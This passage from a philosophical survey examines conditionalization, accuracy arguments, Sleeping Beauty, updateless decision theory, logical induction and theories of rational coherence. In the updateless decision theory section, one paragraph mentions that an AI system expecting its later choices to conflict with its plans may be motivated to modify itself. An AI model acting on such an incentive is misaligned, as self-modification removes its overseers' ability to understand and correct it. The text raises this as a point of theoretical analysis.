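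Horowitz assumes that we judge a plan by the results we expect if we carry it out, and that good results here are accurate credences. A plan for learning E takes effect only if we learn E, so we should ask what is likely given that we learn E. This leads to the rule that Schoenfield derived. We also carry out the plan only if we adopt the credences it specifies, so we should take that into account.

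Suppose that Horowitz likes you to be right and can match her choice of pet to your beliefs. If you believe her pet is red, she will buy the red salamander. If you believe it is spotted, she will buy the spotted one, and if you are undecided, she will toss a coin. You learn that she chose a salamander. A plan to have credence 0.5 in red has a Brier score of 0.25 for that credence, while a plan to be certain of red is sure to score 0. The second plan is more accurate, yet it seems irrational to become certain of red on this evidence.

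Judging plans in advance creates another problem. If you plan to respond rationally, you can assume that your response will be rational whenever you carry out the plan, so you would have to ignore any evidence that you had misjudged what the evidence supports. Schoenfield suggested in 2015 that we might instead judge plans by what happens when we attempt them. But that takes us further from conditionalization. A pilot who may be short of oxygen, for example, could do better by planning to suspend judgement about any calculation made in the air than by trying to conditionalize and getting it wrong.

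Horowitz's solution is to defend a disposition. Connie and Donnie both think that the pet is almost certainly green if it is a lizard. If they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Connie does better because her disposition fits what she already thinks. We can judge dispositions from the outside, so we don't have to credit Connie with everything that will be true when she acts on hers. A disposition to use facts she hadn't learned would make her more accurate, but requiring it would demand omniscience instead of rationality.

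Defenders of planning can answer part of this objection. Joyce and Pettigrew already limit the accuracy argument for probabilism to cases in which credences don't affect the facts, and the same limit would exclude the case of the obliging pet owner. But the limit would not remove the difference between E and having learned E. Zendejas Medina tries to deal with this difference by restricting which plans we must carry out, but Horowitz thinks Zendejas Medina's examples really concern dispositions.

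The accuracy arguments were supposed to explain why an agent's updating should fit its earlier conditional credences, but the move to dispositions may lose that explanation. If Connie's disposition is good because it fits those credences and uses nothing she hasn't learned, we have described what conditionalization requires without giving a further reason for it. Horowitz leaves the details of such a defence open. Until someone supplies them, this version of the argument rests largely on our judgement that Connie is right and Donnie is wrong.

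### Whether the plan binds the later agent

Even a perfect argument for planning to conditionalize doesn't show that the farmer must actually conditionalize in the morning. Pettigrew and Briggs compare her to someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning and sells them to a friend at a small loss that afternoon. He would have more money if he had done neither, but he has changed his mind, which isn't irrational. They think their argument shows that something is wrong when earlier and later credences don't match, but not that an agent must keep to its earlier opinion.

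One could add a principle that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Zendejas Medina supports it with the example of someone who plans to wear a raincoat if it rains, then takes an umbrella instead and gives as his reason that he has learned it is raining. This is no reason to change the plan, which was made for rain. But Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, objects that our reasons for keeping to plans may be practical, such as the effort of making new ones, rather than related to accuracy. The principle also helps little with the case of the farmer who lies awake and changes her mind about the river, since her reason for revising the plan has nothing to do with the storm.

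Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb proposed an argument that doesn't mention plans. In the morning, the farmer considers only the cases that her evidence leaves open, and weights them by her evening credences: 0.3 for a storm with a flood and 0.2 for a storm without one. Staying at 0.4 has a weighted score of 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.14, while moving to 0.6 has 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.12. Dmitri Gallow objected that this is not a true expected score, since the weights add up to only 0.5, and that the argument gives someone who cares only about accuracy no reason to ignore the other cases. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew (2023) replies that such a person cares about how accurate they actually are, and the evidence has shown that the other cases are not actual.

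That is a good reason to ignore nights without a storm, but it is less clear why she should still use her evening credences as weights. She knows they were defective in one way, because they left open whether the storm would arrive, and Rooyakkers quotes Pettigrew's own earlier complaint that nothing compels an agent to keep trusting such credences. She may as well use her old view about the river if she has no new one, but the argument gives her no reason to go back to it if she does.

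For some machines this gap between planning and updating doesn't arise. Rooyakkers discusses a proposal to treat an agent's plan as its disposition to respond to evidence. On this proposal, an agent that fails to conditionalize had the wrong disposition all along, so a requirement on plans is also a requirement on what the agent does. Rooyakkers finds this disappointing as an account of people, whose dispositions are rarely so definite. But it works for agents whose dispositions settle exactly what they will do. If a machine has a fixed updating rule that it cannot change, we can compare the rule with its initial credences before it receives any evidence, and any mismatch will show up later. A machine that can rewrite its rule is in the farmer's position.

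Fixing the rule doesn't improve the machine's initial credences, though, and its designer may not share them. Suppose a flood-warning system starts with the farmer's credences, but its designer knows the river and has credence 0.4 in a flood given a storm. The designer expects the system to score 0.24 after a storm if it stays at 0.4, and 0.28 if it conditionalizes. The designer could do as well by correcting the initial credences and letting the system conditionalize, which would probably be wiser if the system will face many kinds of evidence. But the accuracy arguments don't require this correction, since they show only that the rule and the credences should match.

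The designer can also choose what the system treats as evidence. The system could conditionalize on the exact record from its sensors instead of on the claim that a storm has arrived. It will always receive exactly one of the possible records, and it can be right about the record even when the sensors are wrong about the weather. If it updates this way, Schoenfield's rule and ordinary conditionalization agree. The pet-shop problem remains for any system whose forecasts influence what happens. A designer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to build a forecaster that confidently predicts whatever its predictions can bring about, so the case for making that system conditionalize has to rest on something other than accuracy.

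## Proposed agents that do not simply conditionalize

Conditionalization suits an agent that becomes certain of what it learns, knows what time it is, has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, and makes choices that matter only in the circumstances where it makes them. Many agents fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other rules for them.

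### Learning without certainty

Suppose the farmer looks out at dawn through a dirty window, and her credence in a storm rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She hasn't become certain of anything she could conditionalize on. As Schwarz points out, the standard picture excludes doubts about the evidence, because it assumes that an agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false.

Richard Jeffrey's rule covers her case. If P gives her credences before the glance and Q gives them afterwards, then

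Q(H) = P(H | E) × Q(E) + P(H | not-E) × Q(not-E).

Her evening credence in a flood was 0.6 given a storm and 0.2 given no storm. Her new credence in a flood is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, up from 0.40. If the glance had made her certain of the storm, the rule would have given 0.6, the same as conditionalization.

Most of this follows from the probability rules alone. Any agent that obeys them satisfies the same formula with its new conditional credences in place of the old ones. Jeffrey's rule adds the assumption, called rigidity, that the glance leaves the conditional credences unchanged. This is reasonable if the glance is evidence about the flood only because it is evidence about the storm. If the farmer also noticed that the river was low, she should lower her credence in a flood given a storm, and the rule would give the wrong answer. So she has to judge what her experience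 is evidence about before she can use the rule, and the rule doesn't help her do that.

It also leaves the 0.8 unexplained. Under Judea Pearl's notion of virtual evidence, the farmer derives that number by asking how much more likely she would be to have such a glimpse in a storm than without one. If the answer is four times, her odds on a storm go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a credence of 0.8. The AI researcher Abram Demski finds this more intuitive than a credence that moves to a new value without explanation. It also lets the farmer combine separate observations in any order. If she then hears something half as likely in a storm as without one, her odds fall to 2:1, the same as if she had heard the sound first. But she still has to judge the factor of four herself.

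### Losing track of the time

Conditionalization never raises a credence from 0. An agent that is certain on Sunday that it is not Monday can therefore never come to believe by conditionalizing that it is Monday. People usually solve this by keeping track of the time, but the person in the Sleeping Beauty problem can't.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing that someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will wake on Monday and carry on as normal. If it lands tails, she will wake on Monday, go back to sleep, and wake on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When she wakes and can't tell which day it is, how confident should she be of heads?

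Neta, in *Coherence*, argues that Sleeping Beauty faces two rational requirements that she cannot meet together. Her total evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, because the coin landed heads in only a third of the situations in which she has this experience. Conditionalization keeps her credence at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Neta concludes that conditionalization is still a genuine requirement, and that Beauty is unlucky to be unable to meet both. This protects the rule from the counterexample, but if a conflict with another requirement never counts against a rule, it is hard to see what would. Philosophers who favour 1/2 would also deny that we should measure her evidence by counting situations.

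Accuracy doesn't settle what credence Sleeping Beauty should have in heads when she wakes, because the most accurate credence depends on how often we score her. Let x be that credence. If we score her once per toss, her expected Brier score is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is lowest when x is 1/2. If we score her at every waking, tails counts twice because she wakes twice, and her expected total is 0.5(1 − x)² + x², which is lowest when x is 1/3.

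Beauty may be able to decide what to do without settling on a credence when she wakes. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents after heads and gains 80 cents after tails, because after tails she buys two tickets. She can work out on Sunday that this policy gains 10 cents on average. If the offer comes only on Monday, the policy loses 10 cents on average. She needs only her Sunday credence of 1/2 for both calculations.

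### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Updateless decision theory extends this approach to all choices. Wei Dai first described it in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), such an agent can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* develops the idea for problems like Sleeping Beauty.

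The theory's best-known example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent first learns of the arrangement when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed heads, and asks for the money.

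| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse after heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that conditionalizes is now certain of heads, so it has no chance of getting the $10,000 and keeps its $100. The two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing to pay. But *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, points out that agents following either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand.

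Dai's agent pays the $100 after heads. Dai represents the world as a set of programs that call the agent's decision procedure. When the agent receives an input, it considers how each possible output would affect all the programs it cares about, and does not reset the probability of any program to 0. Paying costs $100 in the heads case, but makes Omega more likely to predict payment in the tails case and so to hand over $10,000. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of the $10,000 after tails by more than one percentage point, so Omega need not be very reliable.

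In more ordinary cases the theory agrees with conditionalization. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it wants the highest average score. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those that remain. If the first ball is red, the agent therefore gives 4/9 for the second, as it would if it conditionalized.

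The two cases differ in whether an agent can choose its response to each piece of evidence separately, as Greaves and Wallace's proof assumes. It can with the urn, since a prediction made after a red ball doesn't affect the score after a white one. It can't in counterfactual mugging, where the agent's response to heads affects what it gets after tails. Judged in advance, the expected payoff is $4,950 lower if the agent updates and then acts on the result. So anyone who accepts conditionalization because an agent expects that plan to do best has the same kind of reason to reject acting on updated credences here.

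An agent could be certain of heads and still hand over the $100, so this doesn't show that it should avoid becoming certain. Credence 1 in heads is perfectly accurate, so the accuracy argument for conditionalization still holds. But an updateless agent's updated credences no longer determine what it does.

Dai revised the theory in 2010. The first version chose an output only for the input it had received, which can cause trouble when an agent has copies. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either button. The revised agent compares complete policies, such as "1 presses left and 2 presses right", and each copy follows its part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. The expected utility of a policy f is

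EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum covers every possible course of events E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best policy once, and from then on simply looks up its response to each input.

### Objections to the updateless agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and rejects the standard of success behind such theories. Suppose an agent can see into two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks it rational to take both, because whatever the agent sees, both boxes together contain $1,000 more. On this view, being richer doesn't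 make people rational, because a predictor can reward irrational people.

A defender of updating can add that an agent able to bind itself before the toss would do so. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. The defence also seems to excuse the coffee drinker with circular preferences, who could keep her penny if she could bind herself to refuse every swap. The two cases differ, however, in that the drinker is certain to end up worse off than she needed to be, whereas an agent that refuses to pay Omega is $100 better off if the coin lands heads.

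*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but treats following them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This resembles resolute choice, except that the agent may never have made a plan. An agent that had not heard of Omega before the toss can only ask what it would have agreed to, and it is less clear why a hypothetical agreement should bind it.

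The reference article also offers a practical reason to build AI systems this way. A system that expects its later choices to conflict with its present plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. But this reason supports only part of the theory. A system that modifies itself today benefits only from predictions that take the modification into account, so it gains nothing by honouring bargains it would have wanted to make before it existed.

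The updateless agent also depends heavily on its starting probabilities. Suppose it originally thought it was as likely to meet Omega as a second predictor, who tosses a coin and after tails gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. Refusing Omega would then be slightly the better policy, and the agent would have to refuse even after meeting Omega and learning that the second predictor was not there. An agent that updates can recover from bad starting probabilities as evidence comes in. Dai treats the probabilities as part of the agent's preferences about how the various programs should run, which makes it harder to call them mistaken. But then the argument for paying depends on the agent still caring about what happens in the tails case after learning that the coin landed heads, and Dai's theory doesn't show that every rational agent must care about that.

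### Reasoners that have not finished thinking

To use Dai's theory, an agent has to estimate how its output affects the output of other programs, including Omega's. This is a mathematical question, and Dai assumed that the agent had some "mathematical intuition" to answer it. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from one's beliefs.

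*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The probability rules then require an agent to be at least as confident of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also mention the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2016 had plenty of evidence but no proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities have since certified a proof written in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). By the ordinary rules, a mathematician who was 95% confident of the hypothesis in 2016 was therefore making a mistake, and a trader who knew the proof could have inflicted a sure loss on them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of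 Philosophy observes, an intermediate credence in an unproved logical truth may reflect a person's evidence better than certainty would.

More computing power won't remove the problem, because no program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. A program can list the theorems one after another, but a sentence that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later. One could excuse an agent from respecting a logical relationship until it finds a proof, but that leaves open what its credences should be in the meantime.

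### A market that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues answer this by treating credences as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. Each share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds sentences to a list of theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

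A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

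A reasoner that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the sentence appeared on the list, the trader's possible losses would stop growing and its profit would grow by 50 cents a day for ever.

The algorithm that meets the criterion starts with a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p will buy below 60 cents, sell above 60 cents, and do nothing at 60 cents. For many sentences at once, the search relies on an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only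 at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so never more than a dollar in total.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and adds more traders each day. The combined trader exploits the market if any efficient trader does, so prices that protect the reasoner from the combined trader protect it from all of them.

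### How one condition yields many requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 features that people have wanted in a reasoner with limited time to think. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and resisting exploitation in practice, and proved that ten others follow. Each proof shows that if the prices kept violating a requirement, an efficient trader could profit from the violations, so the prices would not meet the criterion of resisting exploitation.

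| Requirement | Trader that would exploit violations |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence settles towards a limit. | Buys whenever the price is low and sells whenever it is high. |
| If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices approach a total of $1. | Buys one share of each when the total is too low, and sells one of each when it is too high. |
| If the axioms cannot refute a sentence, its price does not approach $0. | Spends 50 cents on one share, 25 cents on the next and so on, collecting ever more shares for less than $1. |
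| Theorems that follow an easily generated pattern approach $1, even before their proofs arrive. | Buys the ones that are too cheap and waits for the proofs. |

If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general, a logical inductor still comes to expect one of those outputs for each new input, long before it could run the program. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

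Another consequence is that the reasoner's current price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set later, which resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Strict Reflection fails for some self-referential sentences. For example, a sentence might state that its own price on some future day will be below 50 cents. If the reasoner supposes that this price will be exactly 50 cents, it should consider the sentence false, not 50% likely.

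If we condition each day's prices on a new axiom, we get a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. But the criterion does not require tomorrow's prices to equal today's prices conditional on the theorems that arrive overnight. The reasoner will also have had another day to think, and may have noticed patterns it had missed.

The criterion is a weakened Dutch book condition. The usual condition forbids a sure loss to any trader, including one that knows every theorem, while this one forbids only losses to efficient traders that grow without limit. It shares a familiar weakness with the usual condition, since an agent may have credences without being willing to trade at matching prices.

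The weakening also makes the criterion very permissive in the short run. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain violates it only if such errors continue indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on the 23rd day were set to 0. An agent's credences on any particular day therefore cannot violate the criterion, and neither can a machine that runs for a limited time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and there is no computable bound on how long its prices take to become reasonable.

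Two choices in the theory rest on something other than the threat of loss. One is the class of traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the limit to polynomial time is not crucial. A stricter limit would allow faster reasoners that learned fewer patterns. The other choice was to give up a feature that many people would want in a reasoner, which is that it approaches certainty in a true generalization as it checks more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues gave this up because no computable reasoner can do it for every such generalization and also have logically consistent credences in the limit.

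### Radical probabilism

Demski uses logical induction to defend a more general view, which Jeffrey called radical probabilism. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski sets out the assumptions that together make conditionalization the only acceptable way to update. Radical probabilists still accept that an agent's credences at any one time should obey the probability rules. They deny that observation must make an agent certain of something, and that only observation can change its credences. (Logical inductors depart even further from the standard picture, since their credences obey the probability rules only approximately at any given time.)

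This allows the farmer who lies awake to change her mind about the river. The logical induction criterion doesn't require each change of mind to follow a fixed rule, but it rules out an agent whose credence in a flood swings between 0.3 and 0.7 every minute forever, because a trader could repeatedly buy from that agent at 30 cents and sell at 70 cents. This is an advantage over the time-slice view, which makes it hard to criticise such an agent. However, the criterion permits any finite number of swings, so it can't explain why even a few seem irrational.

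Radical probabilists also have to decide which traders a rational agent must be able to avoid being exploited by. A trader with much more computing power could study how a limited agent thinks and exploit the agent in ways it might be unable to prevent. If we exclude every trader that knows more than the agent, we need an account of what the agent knows or could have worked out. Logical induction avoids that question by giving all traders the same kind of limit on their computing time, but this works only because it considers the very long run.

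Logical induction is hard to combine with Dai's theory, though it might seem to supply the mathematical intuition that the theory needed. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid. While an agent's logical inductor still gives "odd" a probability of about 50%, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, it would have to go back to an earlier day's probabilities to find a reason to pay. But the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the probabilities on any particular day. The further back the agent goes, the less it will have learned about how its choices affect Omega's predictions, and neither theory determines which day it should use.

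## Whether there is an agreed list of requirements

An agent is coherent if it meets certain requirements, so calling it coherent is only as definite as the list of those requirements. No list is generally accepted. Broome, in *Rationality*, thinks that the full list "may be very long" and gives only a few examples. Fink, in *A constitutive account of 'rationality requires'*, says that philosophers lack a comprehensive theory of what rationality requires.

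### The lists compared

The best-known lists cover different attitudes:

| List | Preferences | Credences | Beliefs and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Completeness, transitivity, continuity, Independence | None | None |
| Savage | Completeness, transitivity, the sure-thing principle and five other postulates | None directly | None |
| Standard Bayesian rules | None | Probability rules, conditionalization | None |
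| Broome | None | None | No contradictory beliefs or intentions; intend the means to your ends; intend to do what you believe you ought to do |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | No cycles | Probability rules, conditionalization | Broome's examples and several more, such as not believing what you think your evidence fails to support |

The lists from decision theory are premises for theorems, and some are included for mathematical reasons. One of Savage's postulates rules out an agent that is indifferent between all options. Another, together with the rest, requires infinitely many possible states of the world. Nobody thinks an agent is irrational for having only six possibilities to consider, so even someone who accepts Savage's theory must decide which postulates are requirements of rationality.

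The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of coherence requirements omits completeness and Independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs, though the list is not meant to be comprehensive. The encyclopedia calls every requirement on the list controversial, and conditionalization more controversial than the probability rules.

Bayesians also disagree among themselves. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good joked that there were at least 46,656 kinds of Bayesian, a number he got by multiplying the numbers of possible answers to eleven questions. The questions included whether probability judgements are exact or only give a range, whether utilities are brought in from the start, brought in separately or left out, and whether physical probabilities exist, don't exist or are a useful fiction. Many of the questions are about what probabilities are rather than which credences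 fit together, so the count exaggerates the disagreement about coherence. But some of them change the requirements. An agent that gives only ranges breaks a rule that every claim must have one exact credence. Good also asked whether additivity should extend to infinitely many claims, which would forbid some credences that the ordinary rules allow.

Broome's examples are hard to state precisely. Someone who intends to visit Venice may not need to intend to buy a ticket, because a friend might be buying it. Broome therefore requires people to intend a means only if they believe that the end depends on that means and that the means won't happen unless they intend it. Broome also doubts that rationality forbids all inconsistent beliefs. Most people believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which makes their beliefs as a whole inconsistent, but it would be "implausibly demanding" to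 call them irrational for this.

Broome uses two general principles to identify requirements: whether someone is rational depends only on their mind, and rationality involves the mind's internal coherence. These principles leave most cases open, and Broome decides those mainly by intuition. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* quotes a 2013 book in which Broome regrets having no general method to offer.

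People can also agree on a requirement's name and disagree about what it demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On a "narrow-scope" reading, the rule about intending what you believe you ought to do requires Ava to intend to extinguish all human life. On a "wide-scope" reading, it only forbids her to have the belief without the intention, so she can comply by giving up the belief. Critics of the wide-scope reading object that it is odd to drop a belief about what you ought to do just because you don't intend to do it. The accuracy-dominance argument for conditionalization supports only a wide-scope requirement, since the farmer could comply by changing either her credences or her plan.

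Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, counts at least 25 proposed requirements in print and expects the list to change. In one example, Michelle plans to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford to visit only 19. She expects at least one to be closed, so she intends to visit each while knowing that she won't visit them all. If this is rational, a requirement that simply forbids intentions you believe cannot all succeed is wrong. Some philosophers respond that intentions come in degrees, which would add requirements on how strong each intention may be.

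The requirements also come from traditions that have little contact with each other. Transitivity comes from decision theory, the probability rules from Bayesian epistemology, and the rule against going against your own judgement from Aristotelian ethics. Daoust mapped the citations between widely cited works on coherence and found that the recent debate about structural rationality formed a fairly isolated cluster. A theory of what the requirements have in common could help us decide which proposals belong on the list.

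### Avoiding sure loss

One theory counts attitudes as incoherent if they expose an agent to a sure loss of money or accuracy. If we accept the premises of the arguments for each requirement, the theory requires that preferences be acyclic, that credences follow the probability rules, and that plans for updating credences follow conditionalization.

Daoust objects that the theory misses most of Broome's examples. There is no known way to exploit someone just because they fail to intend the means to their ends, or fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. Appealing to accuracy doesn't account for the missing examples either. Suppose the farmer believes that her evidence is good enough to justify believing in a storm, but doesn't believe that a storm is coming. If a true belief scores 1, a false belief −1 and no belief 0, she scores 1 when she is right about her evidence. If she also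 came to believe that a storm was coming, she would score only 0 when she was right about the evidence but no storm came. If she dropped her belief about the evidence instead, she would score 0 even when it was true. Daoust checks the other combinations and finds none that is better in every case.

The theory also has trouble with the commonly proposed requirement that an agent believe what follows from its beliefs. An agent might have credence 0.9 in P, 0.9 in "if P then Q", and only 0.8 in Q. If it believes whatever it considers at least 85% likely, it will believe both premises but not the conclusion. This violates the requirement, even though the agent's credences obey the probability rules and its beliefs may be the ones it expects to be most accurate.

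Exposure to loss can also put too much on the list. The diner who expects to forget last night's spaghetti will accept a losing pair of bets, although she has made no mistake. A defender could limit the theory to losses that come from an agent's current attitudes and plans, but then it would need an account of which losses count. (There is also the doubt about whether a loss explains irrationality or only reveals it.)

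### Attitudes that can all succeed

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez 2023) starts from the idea that attitudes can succeed or fail. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. The paper's theory applies to a description of some of an agent's attitudes at one time, including any relevant attitudes that the agent lacks. On this theory, the attitudes are coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world where they all succeed and the description is still correct.

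The second condition deals with missing attitudes. Suppose the shopper believes that the trip requires intending to get on the bike now, but does not intend to get on it. In any world where the trip succeeds and the belief is true, the shopper does intend to get on the bike, so the original description is wrong.

Fullhart and Martinez derive the requirement that preferences be acyclic from the idea that preferring A to B involves judging that A is better than B. If someone's preferences run in a circle, the matching judgements cannot all be true in any possible world, so at least one of them is false. This argument assumes that "better than" cannot run in a circle, which a defender of circular preferences might well deny. It also does not establish completeness. The collector's preferences can all succeed in a world where the egg is better than the egg with a dollar less, and neither is better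 or worse than the album. The Allais preferences, which violate Independence, can also all succeed unless the betterness of gambles obeys that axiom, which is the point in dispute.

The theory needs an adjustment for credences, since a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false. Fullhart and Martinez say that a set of credences is incoherent if some other set is more accurate in every possible world. This yields the probability rules, but only by relying on the accuracy argument and its assumptions about how to measure accuracy. They also consider counting a credence as successful if it matches the probability of the claim on the agent's evidence. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in no rain then cannot both succeed, but this assumes that degrees of evidential support obey the probability rules.

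The theory cannot support conditionalization because it describes an agent at one time. We could add the farmer's plan to the description and reuse the dominance argument, but the argument would then cover only her plan, not what she does in the morning.

The hardest case for the theory is akrasia, which means failing to intend what you believe you ought to do. If Ava's neighbour Ben believes that he ought to apologise but doesn't intend to, his belief can be true while he still lacks the intention. Fullhart and Martinez offer two replies. The first is to deny that akrasia is incoherent and treat it as a failure to respond to reasons. The second is to say that believing you ought to do something already involves intending to do it, so that akrasia is either impossible or a conflict between two intentions. The disagreement about the list then becomes a disagreement about the nature of moral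 belief.

Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, defends a similar theory that takes more account of the agent's point of view. Fink counts attitudes as irrational only if it is logically transparent that they cannot all succeed together, the agent could infer this, and the agent has no justification for denying it. This would excuse people who miss an inconsistency that only a long proof could reveal. It also means that two agents with the same attitudes can be under different requirements if one is a better reasoner.

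### Attitudes that reasons can support together

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter explain incoherence by appealing to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiesewetter holds that attitudes are incoherent if, whatever the situation, the agent's reasons fail to support at least one of them. Contradictory beliefs easily fit this account because no evidence sufficiently supports both a claim and its denial. The theory can also account for Ben's case. If his reasons support believing that he ought to apologise, they arguably support intending to apologise, so either his belief or his lack of intention is a mistake.

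This account works less well when reasons permit more than one response. Your reasons might permit you to go to the supermarket without requiring it, in which case they also permit you not to get on your bike. You could then intend to go, believe that you must get on the bike to get there, and not intend to get on it, and no single attitude would lack support. Kiesewetter replies that intentions you won't carry out tend to waste resources, which gives you a reason against the combination.

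The same problem affects the probability rules. If the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a claim, it presumably permits either 0.4 or 0.39 in its denial. An agent could then choose 0.61 and 0.4, which add up to 1.01 instead of 1. One can avoid this only by denying that evidence ever permits more than one credence.

Whether the theory yields acyclic preferences depends on whether reasons for preferring one option to another can run in a circle. The coffee drinker has an intelligible reason for each of her three preferences, so her critic must show that the reasons can't all be good enough. Conditionalization raises the same difficulty here as for the time-slice view, because if the evidence about the river permits several credences, it may support the farmer's credences on both days.

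Fitting each requirement into the theory takes a lot of work. Daoust notes that Kiesewetter needs two chapters to cover only four requirements. *Structural Irrationality Does Not Consist in Having Attitudes You Ought Not to Have* makes the more general objection that the theory depends on three claims about what we may and ought to believe and intend, and that these claims seem plausible only when we consider them separately.

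### Attitudes that survive self-knowledge

Worsnip turns the constitutive view of coherence into a psychological test. On this test, attitudes are incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one when you are fully aware of having them all. He describes a philosopher who would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, rather volunteer than watch television, and rather watch television than work on the article. The philosopher can hold these preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. Someone who declared all three at once would seem to be joking, and Worsnip thinks that if that person felt no pressure to change them, they would be only partial desires, not overall preferences.

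The test therefore yields acyclic preferences, but this result depends heavily on what we call a preference, as Gustafsson's coffee drinker shows. She can calmly explain her whole cycle of preferences, giving a reason for each. Worsnip would have to say that she is misdescribing her own attitudes. He defends that kind of verdict by arguing that any theory of belief or preference will imply that some people are wrong about what they believe or prefer.

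Worsnip leaves open whether the probability rules pass his test, and Daoust argues that they fail it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to people as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about social justice, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. More than 80% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People made this mistake even when they compared only those two statements. Worsnip's test requires people to be aware of their attitudes but not of the conflict between them, and these people apparently were aware of their attitudes.

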